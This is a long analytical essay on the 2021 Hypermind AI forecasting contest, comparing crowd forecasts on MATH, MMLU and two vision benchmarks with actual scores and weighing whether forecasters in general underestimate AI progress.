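# The Hypermind contest as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress

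## The 2021 contest, its forecasts and the scores that followed

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest to forecast AI progress. They ran it through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, which listed it as "Arising Intelligence". Entrants predicted the best scores AI systems would reach by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that let researchers compare AI systems' scores from different years. The best score to date on a benchmark is called the state of the art.

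Within a year of the 2021 Hypermind contest, scores on two of its four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, had risen far beyond what the crowd thought likely. Writers on AI now often cite the contest as proof that forecasters underestimate AI progress. That conclusion follows only if the crowd's numbers reflected what the forecasters believed, other forecasters erred in the same direction, and mistakes about benchmarks carry over to forecasts of much more advanced AI.

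### The four benchmarks

Of the contest's benchmarks, MATH is the most often cited. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, assembled its 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of mixed colors and one yellow pair. The system has to produce the answer itself rather than choose from options, and a program checks whether it is correct.

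The problems are hard for people too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave several university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models at the time got between 3.0% and 6.9%, and bigger models did only slightly better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from that trend that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. GPT-3, then one of the largest models, had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. They concluded that large gains would probably require new algorithms.

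MMLU is broader and more forgiving. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it as a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students gathered from free sources, such as practice papers for professional exams. In one physics question, someone throws a ball straight down, and the test-taker must choose whether its acceleration just after release, ignoring air resistance, is 9.8 m/s², more, less, or impossible to tell without the speed. The answer is 9.8 m/s², the same as for a dropped ball. With four options, blind guessing earns about 25%.

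The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 is the second version of a video collection that Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) described in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*. Each short clip shows a simple action, which the system must match to one of 174 caption templates, such as "Picking [something] up", whatever the object is.

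Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well an image classifier performs when someone is trying to fool it. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. An attacking program makes tiny changes to each picture, and the score is the share that the classifier still gets right. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) gives the usual limit on those changes as 8/255, which means that no color value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. A common procedure is useful because, according to *RobustBench* (2020), researchers who test their own defenses tend to overestimate them. The result on Adversarial CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to a measure of reliability than of raw ability.

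### How the contest worked

The contest had six questions, four about the benchmarks and two about computing power. According to Steinhardt's *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), one of the computing questions was how the largest Chinese machine-learning experiment would compare with the largest American one. The crowd expected the Chinese experiment to be larger by 2025, although the American one was about six times as big at the time of the forecast. The other question was about the computing power that particular organizations would use.

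Each question offered $5,000 in prizes, for a total of $30,000. The prize money for each yearly round rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. About 60 to 70 people took part in the benchmark questions, which stayed open until the end of September 2021. The modest prizes and the limits that Hypermind's interface placed on forecasts were later given as reasons to discount the result.

Entrants gave a probability distribution over the possible scores, and Hypermind paid them by something close to a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster's expected reward is highest when she states the probabilities she believes. For example, suppose the penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Someone who believes an event is 70% likely then expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

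Other payment schemes lack this property. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, pointed out that a tournament with prizes only for the top few places gives people a reason to distort their probabilities, since an extreme forecast that turns out to be right wins more than a sensible one. Hypermind's scheme was better in this respect, but it still divided a fixed pot, so entrants gained at each other's expense and had no financial reason to share good arguments.

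*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) reproduced the rules for what counted as a score, which were fairly permissive. On MATH, developers could train a system in any way that kept the test problems out of the training data, and the system could write out its working before answering. A system that was not public could count if its result appeared in a paper or an official company announcement. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases.

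Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for the contest, as Steinhardt later confirmed. Its *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) lists a $147,180 contract from March 2021 for forecasts on AI development. This contract probably funded the contest, but the entry is not specific to it, and Open Philanthropy had a second AI contract with Hypermind.

### The forecasts for June 2022

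The crowd's median forecast for the MATH score in June 2022 was 12.7%, meaning it thought the score was equally likely to be higher or lower. The 90% credible interval is the range around the median that the crowd thought had a 90% chance of containing the score. It leaves out 5% at each end, so its upper edge is the 95th percentile. If the score is above the median, the forecasters underestimated it. Even an excellent forecaster should underestimate half the time, so one underestimate proves very little. A score above the 95th percentile, called a tail miss, is stronger evidence because the crowd gave a score that high less than a one in twenty chance.

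Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. It cannot be judged from a single forecast, but over many forecasts, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Crowd's median for June 2022 | Actual score | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
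| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

Two of the four outcomes fell outside the intervals, both on the high side. If the four were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss at least two about 5% of the time. The true figure is higher because they were not really independent: progress in large language models drove both MATH and MMLU. The video result was an underestimate only in the weak sense. Progress fell short of the forecast only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which worried Steinhardt because it was the one benchmark that measured something like safety.

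The state of the art on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021, and the crowd expected it to improve by 5.8 points in under a year. It improved by 43.4 points, about seven and a half times as much. In an invited talk later in 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt called the progress "much faster than predicted".

The MMLU miss was smaller and more gradual. The best score was about 50% when entrants made their forecasts. In December 2021 Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, reached 60.0%, which exceeded the crowd's median forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, set the final figure of 67.5% in March 2022. Both were general language models that did well on many other tasks, and neither was built specifically for MMLU.

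### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH score came from Google's Minerva. Google started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. Google kept the pages' formulas, which were often stripped out of earlier collections of web text. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step before giving an answer, a method called chain of thought.

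*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Minerva, shows how much each method added to the model's score on MATH. PaLM alone scored 8.8%, and the extra training raised that to 33.6%. The remaining 16.7 points came from majority voting, in which the model attempts each problem many times (here 64) and submits its most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so incorrect attempts tend to give different answers while correct attempts agree.

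At least one of these simple ingredients had looked unpromising. In 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out their steps before answering, accuracy went down. Their extrapolation about size also proved wrong. A smaller version of Minerva, with 62 billion parameters, scored 43.4% with voting, passing the 40% mark with roughly a third as many parameters as GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues were more or less right that progress would need new methods and not just bigger models, but they did not foresee how soon the methods would arrive or how simple they would be.

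Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the official score would have been near 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate. The first-year result on MATH therefore depends heavily on one announcement, but the results for later years do not.

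### The later rounds

In 2021 the crowd's forecast for MATH was strikingly high. The median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped build the benchmark and expected it to stay hard, wrote that the 2025 figure "still just seems wild to me". He was not sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and revised his expectations of AI upward.

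Minerva came within two points of the crowd's 2025 figure three years early.

| Date | Crowd's 2021 median for MATH | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% (94.8% by the end of the year) |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% (about 97% on a 500-problem subset) |

The 2023 score came from OpenAI researchers who had trained a version of GPT-4 on worked solutions. It is conservative because the same researchers got about ten points more by using a second model to pick the best of many solutions. However, they had trained the second model on data that the contest's rules excluded. GPT-4 had by then reached 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had meanwhile made new predictions for 2023, which are a separate test from the 2021 ones.

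The last two rounds appear to have no published resolution. In July 2022, Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' predictions into one crowd forecast, opened two questions that were meant to resolve the same way as Hypermind's: *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. Both closed in June 2025 and were still awaiting resolution that autumn.

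A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% for the period up to the end of 2024. That matches the score of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The record for June 2025 must be at least as high, since a record cannot fall. By then developers were reporting 97.3% and more on MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems, so those scores are not strictly comparable. On either set of problems, MATH was saturated, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer registered progress.

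The evidence for June 2024 is less exact, but the record was already 69.6% a year earlier, more than twice the crowd's median forecast of 31% for that date. These later comparisons use only the medians, which show that the crowd underestimated MATH scores in all four years, by more than 35 points each time. Whether the 2024 and 2025 scores also fell in the upper tails of the crowd's distributions depends on how much probability it gave to high scores, and its distributions for those years were presumably wider than the one for 2022.

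## Who cites the result, and whether the contest alone supports the claim

Taken alone, the Hypermind contest supports only the conclusion that one crowd in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on two benchmarks. It doesn't support the broader conclusion writers usually draw, partly because they changed or dropped details in retelling the result and partly because the contest itself had weaknesses.

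### Who has cited it

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, concluded that the progress of language models had surprised experts, and the contest was her first piece of evidence. In an article for the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra and Piper (2023) wrote that superforecasters "massively undershot reality" on both MATH and MMLU. Besides the contest, they cited surveys of AI researchers and researchers' own admissions of surprise.

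The result had already caused alarm on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One reader wrote in 2022 that Steinhardt's review of the first year had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk" than any other post that year, though perhaps for no good reason. The reader was disturbed that something had happened after Steinhardt and several respected forecasters had all thought it very unlikely.

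Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) quotes an entrant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The entrant had read about the MATH result and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". At least some later forecasts therefore came from people who already knew that the contest's forecasters had underestimated progress.

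HunterJay (2024), the pseudonymous writer of *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* on LessWrong, used the result more carefully. To rebut the idea that AI progress had slowed, HunterJay compared the crowd's forecasts for 2024 with the scores at the time. The comparison showed that progress had been faster than people expected in 2021, but HunterJay said it did not show that current forecasts were still too low. A commenter added that the 2021 forecasters probably expected less investment in AI than followed, so progress per dollar might have been slower than they expected even though total progress was faster. HunterJay had no data to settle this.

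The contest came up again on LessWrong in 2025. One poster compared the 2021 forecasts for MATH with the 2025 scores and argued that forecasters go badly wrong when they rely on past cases and none is similar. A reader replied that this may be true of superintelligence but not of benchmarks, since forecasters can now study progress on plenty of older ones.

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, inviting readers to challenge his view that Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI too late and had underestimated the risk. In the comments, he suggested that the organization might have conveyed to superforecasters what kind of disagreement it wanted to hear. A commenter thought a simpler explanation was that nearly everyone had underestimated AI, and cited Steinhardt's contest, which the commenter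 believed Open Philanthropy had not funded.

Steinhardt corrected the commenter, saying that Open Philanthropy had funded the contest. This makes the contest less independent of the organization than the commenter supposed. But Hypermind paid entrants for accuracy and, as far as one entrant could tell, let anyone enter, so the funder's opinions seem unlikely to have lowered the forecasts. Steinhardt guessed that the funding mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters.

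Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the result without naming Hypermind in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. One chart shows the crowd's MATH forecasts for June 2022 and marks Minerva's score with a red star far above them. The caption identifies the forecasts only as professional and made in August 2021. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did not mention the contest in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026).

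### What the citations change

Steinhardt's original announcement, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, called the entrants "professional forecasters". Cotra and Piper called them superforecasters, which strictly means something else. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* explains that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on the company's public site before it will consider certifying them as superforecasters, a kind of requirement that Hypermind's entrants did not have to meet.

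Steinhardt has used the word "superforecaster" loosely. His 2023 review ranked "Hypermind superforecasters" last among the groups he compared, and in 2022 he called Eli Lifland, who had entered the contest, a superforecaster. Lifland replied that he was not one in the official sense, though some people now use the word for anyone with a good general record. The 2025 LessWrong poster also wrote "superforecasters" at first, but changed it to "forecasters" after a reader objected that Hypermind's interface and pay were too poor to justify the label. The distinction matters because a failure by the best forecasters available would be much stronger evidence about forecasting than a failure by whoever signed up.

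Aschenbrenner's caption also states as fact something Steinhardt only suspected, that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse than the crowd. Steinhardt said that nobody had recorded predictions that could confirm this. His evidence was that he had expected less progress than the crowd, that he believed his colleagues expected less still, and that at least one person had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Aschenbrenner's main text goes further and refers to a survey of researchers that predicted minimal progress, but the footnote to that sentence contains only Steinhardt's anecdote about the person who called MATH pointless.

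Cotra and Piper also gave MMLU's starting score as 44%, which was GPT-3's result from 2020, but the best score when the crowd made its forecasts was 49.8%. This error makes the forecasts look better than they were. The crowd expected a gain of 13 points over 44%, and the actual gain was about 24 points, so progress was 1.8 times what they expected, compared with 2.4 times when measured from 49.8%.

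The most consequential omission is the vision benchmarks. Cotra and Piper discussed only MATH and MMLU, and Aschenbrenner charted only MATH, so their readers would not learn that the crowd came within four points on both vision benchmarks in 2022, or that it expected too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10. HunterJay included all four benchmarks and found that by 2024 progress on both vision benchmarks had fallen somewhat short of the forecasts. The contest forecasts therefore erred in both directions, and all the large errors were about language models.

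### Did the interface make the forecasts too narrow?

On some questions Hypermind capped a forecast's standard deviation, which measures its spread. Entrants who were very unsure had to submit forecasts that looked more confident than they felt. A score that fell just outside the crowd's 90% interval might have fallen inside it without the cap.

Lifland complained about these limits in 2021, before any results were in. He wrote that they seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much too narrow. In his notes on MMLU he asked, "Why is the max SD so low???" After the first results, he estimated a chance of about 40% that the MMLU score would have fallen inside his own 90% interval if the interface had been less restrictive, and he thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval. The MMLU tail miss is therefore doubtful evidence of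 what people believed.

On MATH, by contrast, Lifland had not reached the limit, though he would have liked to combine two curves, one for ordinary progress and one for a breakthrough. He was about 90% sure that even then the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 90% chance to ordinary progress, with scores below 20%, and a 10% chance to a breakthrough, with scores spread evenly between 20% and 60%. Her 95th percentile is then 40%, so Minerva's score of 50.3% is still above it. To bring that score inside her interval, she would have to raise the chance of a breakthrough to about 21%. That is a very different view of AI from the one the crowd expressed, and she would not have adopted it just because the input box was wider.

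The limits on width also cannot explain why the medians were too low, but another feature of the interface might. A contestant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* recalled that Hypermind displayed the current score on its charts, and guessed that this drew poorly informed entrants' forecasts toward that score. This could have affected the forecasts for 2022, but it is a weak explanation for the later ones, since the crowd expected the MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 52% by 2025.

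Steinhardt reported the crowd's range for that 2025 forecast as roughly 40% to 60%, and warned that the interface may have made it artificially narrow. The actual score was at least 94.8%. The range would have had to be far wider to include that score, and nobody can now tell how wide a range the crowd would have chosen with a different interface.

### Were the prizes too small or the forecasters too weak?

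The prize money averaged about $20 per entrant for each yearly forecast on a benchmark. For 2022, the average was $7 or $8 if Hypermind divided that round's smaller prize pool equally among the six questions.

Small prizes could bias the forecasts as well as add random error. Someone who spends five minutes on a question will probably look at the current score and add a little, which produces forecasts that are too low when a field is moving quickly.

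The entrants may also have lacked the right skills, since most forecasting contests are about politics and world events. Steinhardt first replied that they had at least done better than he had. By the time of the 2025 dispute, he partly agreed with the critics, writing that the forecasters he got "seemed not super good at AI questions" or perhaps had not tried hard enough.

There is some evidence that the forecasters made an avoidable mistake. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that researchers had tried very few systems on MATH by 2021, so forecasters had reason to be unsure what better methods would achieve. He also cited LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication, almost exactly the jump later seen on MATH. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though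 he admitted he was speaking with hindsight. Lifland similarly concluded that in his own forecast he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise, and to how many easy improvements were likely to follow the surge of interest in language models after GPT-3.

If low pay or lack of skill caused the error, however, more skilled, better-paid forecasters should have expected more progress. Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record and a particular interest in AI. He paid it about $2,500, half of what Hypermind's whole crowd could win on a benchmark over four years. The group used a tool that let it enter a forecast of any shape, so the complaint about the interface does not apply to its forecast either.

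Samotsvety forecast the best MATH score for 2026 and gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than Minerva's 50.3%. The group's median must therefore have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52%. The better-paid and more carefully chosen forecasters thus expected less progress than the crowd. Lifland had also been less optimistic than the crowd about both MATH and MMLU.

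This is the best reply to the first three objections, but it has limits. Steinhardt inferred that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of a Samotsvety forecast for 2022. That is likely, but the 2026 forecast does not prove it. Because a record cannot fall, the forecast implies only that the group should have given reaching 50.3% by 2022 at most about a 25% chance, and a tail miss requires less than 5%. Lifland is also a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be fully independent.

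Forecasters did underestimate progress on the MATH benchmark. The record had reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, at least 44 points above Samotsvety's median forecast for 2026.

### Did one day decide the result?

If Google had announced Minerva one day later, the crowd's MATH forecast for 2022 would have been an ordinary overestimate, and MMLU would have been the only tail miss among the four benchmarks. A perfectly calibrated crowd would have at least one such miss about a third of the time. If the limits on forecast width also caused the MMLU miss, nothing in the first round would have been remarkable.

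Forecasting misses rarely seem to depend on a paper published the day before the deadline. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed the largest misses in an earlier set of AI forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus and found none that seemed to do so.

The objection is strong against anyone who cites only the 2022 figures, as Aschenbrenner did in his chart, but it does little to defend the crowd's forecast of progress on MATH. If Minerva had appeared a day later, on July 1, the crowd's large error would have moved from the first year to the second. Minerva would have counted toward the 2023 round, for which the crowd's median was 21%. Its score of 50.3% was already more than double that, and the record by that round's deadline was 69.6%.

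### How much can four benchmarks show?

If a crowd is perfectly calibrated, each of its 90% intervals has a 10% chance of missing. If the four outcomes are also independent, the chance of no misses is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 65.6%, and the chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 29.2%. That leaves a 5.2% chance of two or more, which is what happened in 2022. On this calculation, the crowd was probably not calibrated, though bad luck is possible.

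The outcomes were not independent, however, because language models drove the scores on both MATH and MMLU. In the extreme case where the forecasts for these two benchmarks always miss together, the chance that both miss is 10%. Adding the small chance that only the two vision forecasts miss brings the chance of at least two misses to 10.9%. The right figure for the real contest is between 5.2% and 10.9%, if each of the crowd's intervals had the 10% chance of a miss that it appeared to have.

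The later rounds provide less evidence than the same number of independent rounds would. In 2023 GPT-4 was responsible for the record on both benchmarks, so those two errors again had a common cause. Once Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH, the crowd's medians for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all certain to be too low, and its median for 2025 was less than two points above that score. The four underestimates on MATH are therefore closer to one surprise than to four, although later models made the errors larger.

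Counting misses ignores how large they were. Minerva's score was nearly four times the crowd's median forecast, and a calibrated crowd should make an error that large very rarely. The exact probability depends on the tails of the crowd's distribution, which is the part the interface distorted. Even a precise probability would apply only to this crowd and its failure to foresee the rise of large language models, and one such failure cannot show that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress.

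## Whether Metaculus, superforecasters and expert panels made the same error

Superforecasters and expert panels also underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, though usually by less than Hypermind's crowd had in 2021. The Metaculus crowd's 2022 forecasts were close on both MATH and MMLU. But forecasters often overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, as well as progress in climate technology.

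### The forecasts for June 2023

After the first year's results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. On July 17, 2022, less than three weeks after Google announced Minerva, he registered probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU, but neither result was far from the middle of his distribution.

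The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were similar but a little more optimistic. Steinhardt judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had, since the larger of his two errors was on MMLU.

Hypermind's forecasters had an advantage because their new round stayed open until August 14 and they could read Steinhardt's forecasts first. They did well on MATH, where their narrow distribution contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside their distribution. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt called too low at the time. He estimated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%.

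Secrecy explains part of the MMLU error. GPT-4 set the record, and one entrant later said they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. But most Metaculus users presumably didn't know the score either, and their forecasts were much closer than Hypermind's.

Steinhardt also reviewed the reasoning behind his forecasts. His MATH forecast did well partly because its errors offset each other. He had listed several possible sources of improvement and expected only some of them to materialize, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Both mistakes lowered his forecast. A third mistake raised it: he overlooked the chance that the next record-holder would have less mathematical training than Minerva, which it did.

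He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), then the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking rests on little evidence, because there were only two questions, GPT-4 results determined both answers, and the groups forecast at different times.

The evidence for the XPT's place in the ranking is weaker still, because its entrants forecast scores for 2024, not 2023. Steinhardt had to use the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 as a stand-in for the truth. He compared the forecasts using the probability Metaculus gave that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which would have been 5% if Metaculus had agreed with the group. For the superforecasters it was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and for the experts about 15% and 30%. Both groups looked too pessimistic about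 progress, but only compared with another forecast, made with a year's more information.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT avoided some weaknesses of the Hypermind contest. Its superforecasters had proven records, and entrants had months to think. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the 169 forecasters went through four stages, and that the organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

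The superforecasters' first forecasts were very low. Their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva achieved at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. Steinhardt acknowledged that some superforecasters may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have looked better only because they had already heard about Minerva.

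By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome on four AI questions, including one about QuALITY, a benchmark of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
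| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, the figure is presumably the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025. For a benchmark, the natural reading is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual result, because the chance of that exact score would be tiny whatever the forecaster believed. On that reading, the MATH result was at about the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th.

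The superforecasters and experts made milder errors than Hypermind did in 2021. None of the three benchmark results fell in the tail of either group's forecasts, and the experts' QuALITY forecast was close to the actual result. The only outcome that either group gave less than a 5% chance was the Olympiad result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

All eight figures are below 50%, however, and a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% only about 0.1% of the time, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time. The questions were not independent, since similar advances in language models affected all four results. In the extreme case where one surprise decided all four, those chances would rise to 9.7% and 24.6%. Bad luck is therefore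 a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results unless the four questions were almost a single question, though it is a better explanation for the experts' results.

Despite the experts' advantage on AI, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

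The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be due as much to optimism as to knowledge.

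The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change is sensible on such questions, but doing the same on AI benchmarks would lead forecasters to underestimate progress, as the superforecasters did.

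Accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so knowing who forecast well up to 2025 does little to help decide whose estimate of the danger from AI to trust.

### Studies that found no error, or the opposite one

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a separate set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the 69 of its 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023 and found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each true answer fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the crowd is calibrated, and bunch toward the top if it tends to underestimate progress.

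Taken together, the percentiles gave no evidence of bias in either direction, but only because two opposite errors offset each other. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though by too little to rule out chance. A tournament with more benchmark questions might well have shown underestimation overall.

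Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another concerned the number of new papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. So the study is good evidence that forecasters don't underestimate everything connected with AI, but its benchmark results are consistent with Hypermind's.

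Earlier evidence was less favorable to that claim. A July 2021 analysis, which Prieto summarizes, covered 64 AI questions on Metaculus, all of which had resolved before the Hypermind contest opened. It found weak, inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus' record that summer therefore gave no reason to adjust AI forecasts upward, and perhaps a slight reason to adjust them downward.

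A later study by Metaculus covered all 152 AI questions that had resolved by 2023. The site's forecasts were clearly better than chance but less accurate than its forecasts on other subjects. The lower accuracy supports the view that AI is hard to predict, but it does not show that forecasters tended to underestimate or overestimate progress.

The clearest examples of people expecting too much come from public predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* graded 12 predictions about that year and rated nine as expecting too much. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, but the best score was 37.2%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The review did not treat the number of lines as a relevant measure, and it marked his prediction false in the sense it considered important.

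This was a convenience sample. According to the review, people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive, so their predictions show the errors that enthusiasts make. The XPT and Hypermind are better evidence about forecasters in general because they asked all participants the same questions.

The enthusiasts' errors were also often short delays. One of the 12 predictions was a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. AI solved one in September 2026, about eight months after the deadline. Todd (2026) likewise found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted for six months' time tended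 to arrive in six to 18 months.

### What the LEAP panel expected

By 2025 forecasters had four years of surprising benchmark results to learn from. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that shows whether they had adjusted enough. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

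One of the panel's first questions was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a math PhD student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, who is on the panel, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

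The panel also forecast LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, in a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.

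The jump is less dramatic than it looks in percentages. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 thus added two to the number of problems AI systems had already solved.

Luck can also matter with so few problems. A system with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in 20, and a lucky record is more likely because the record is the best score among many systems. But Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which is much too high for luck to explain.

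A third forecast was of the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

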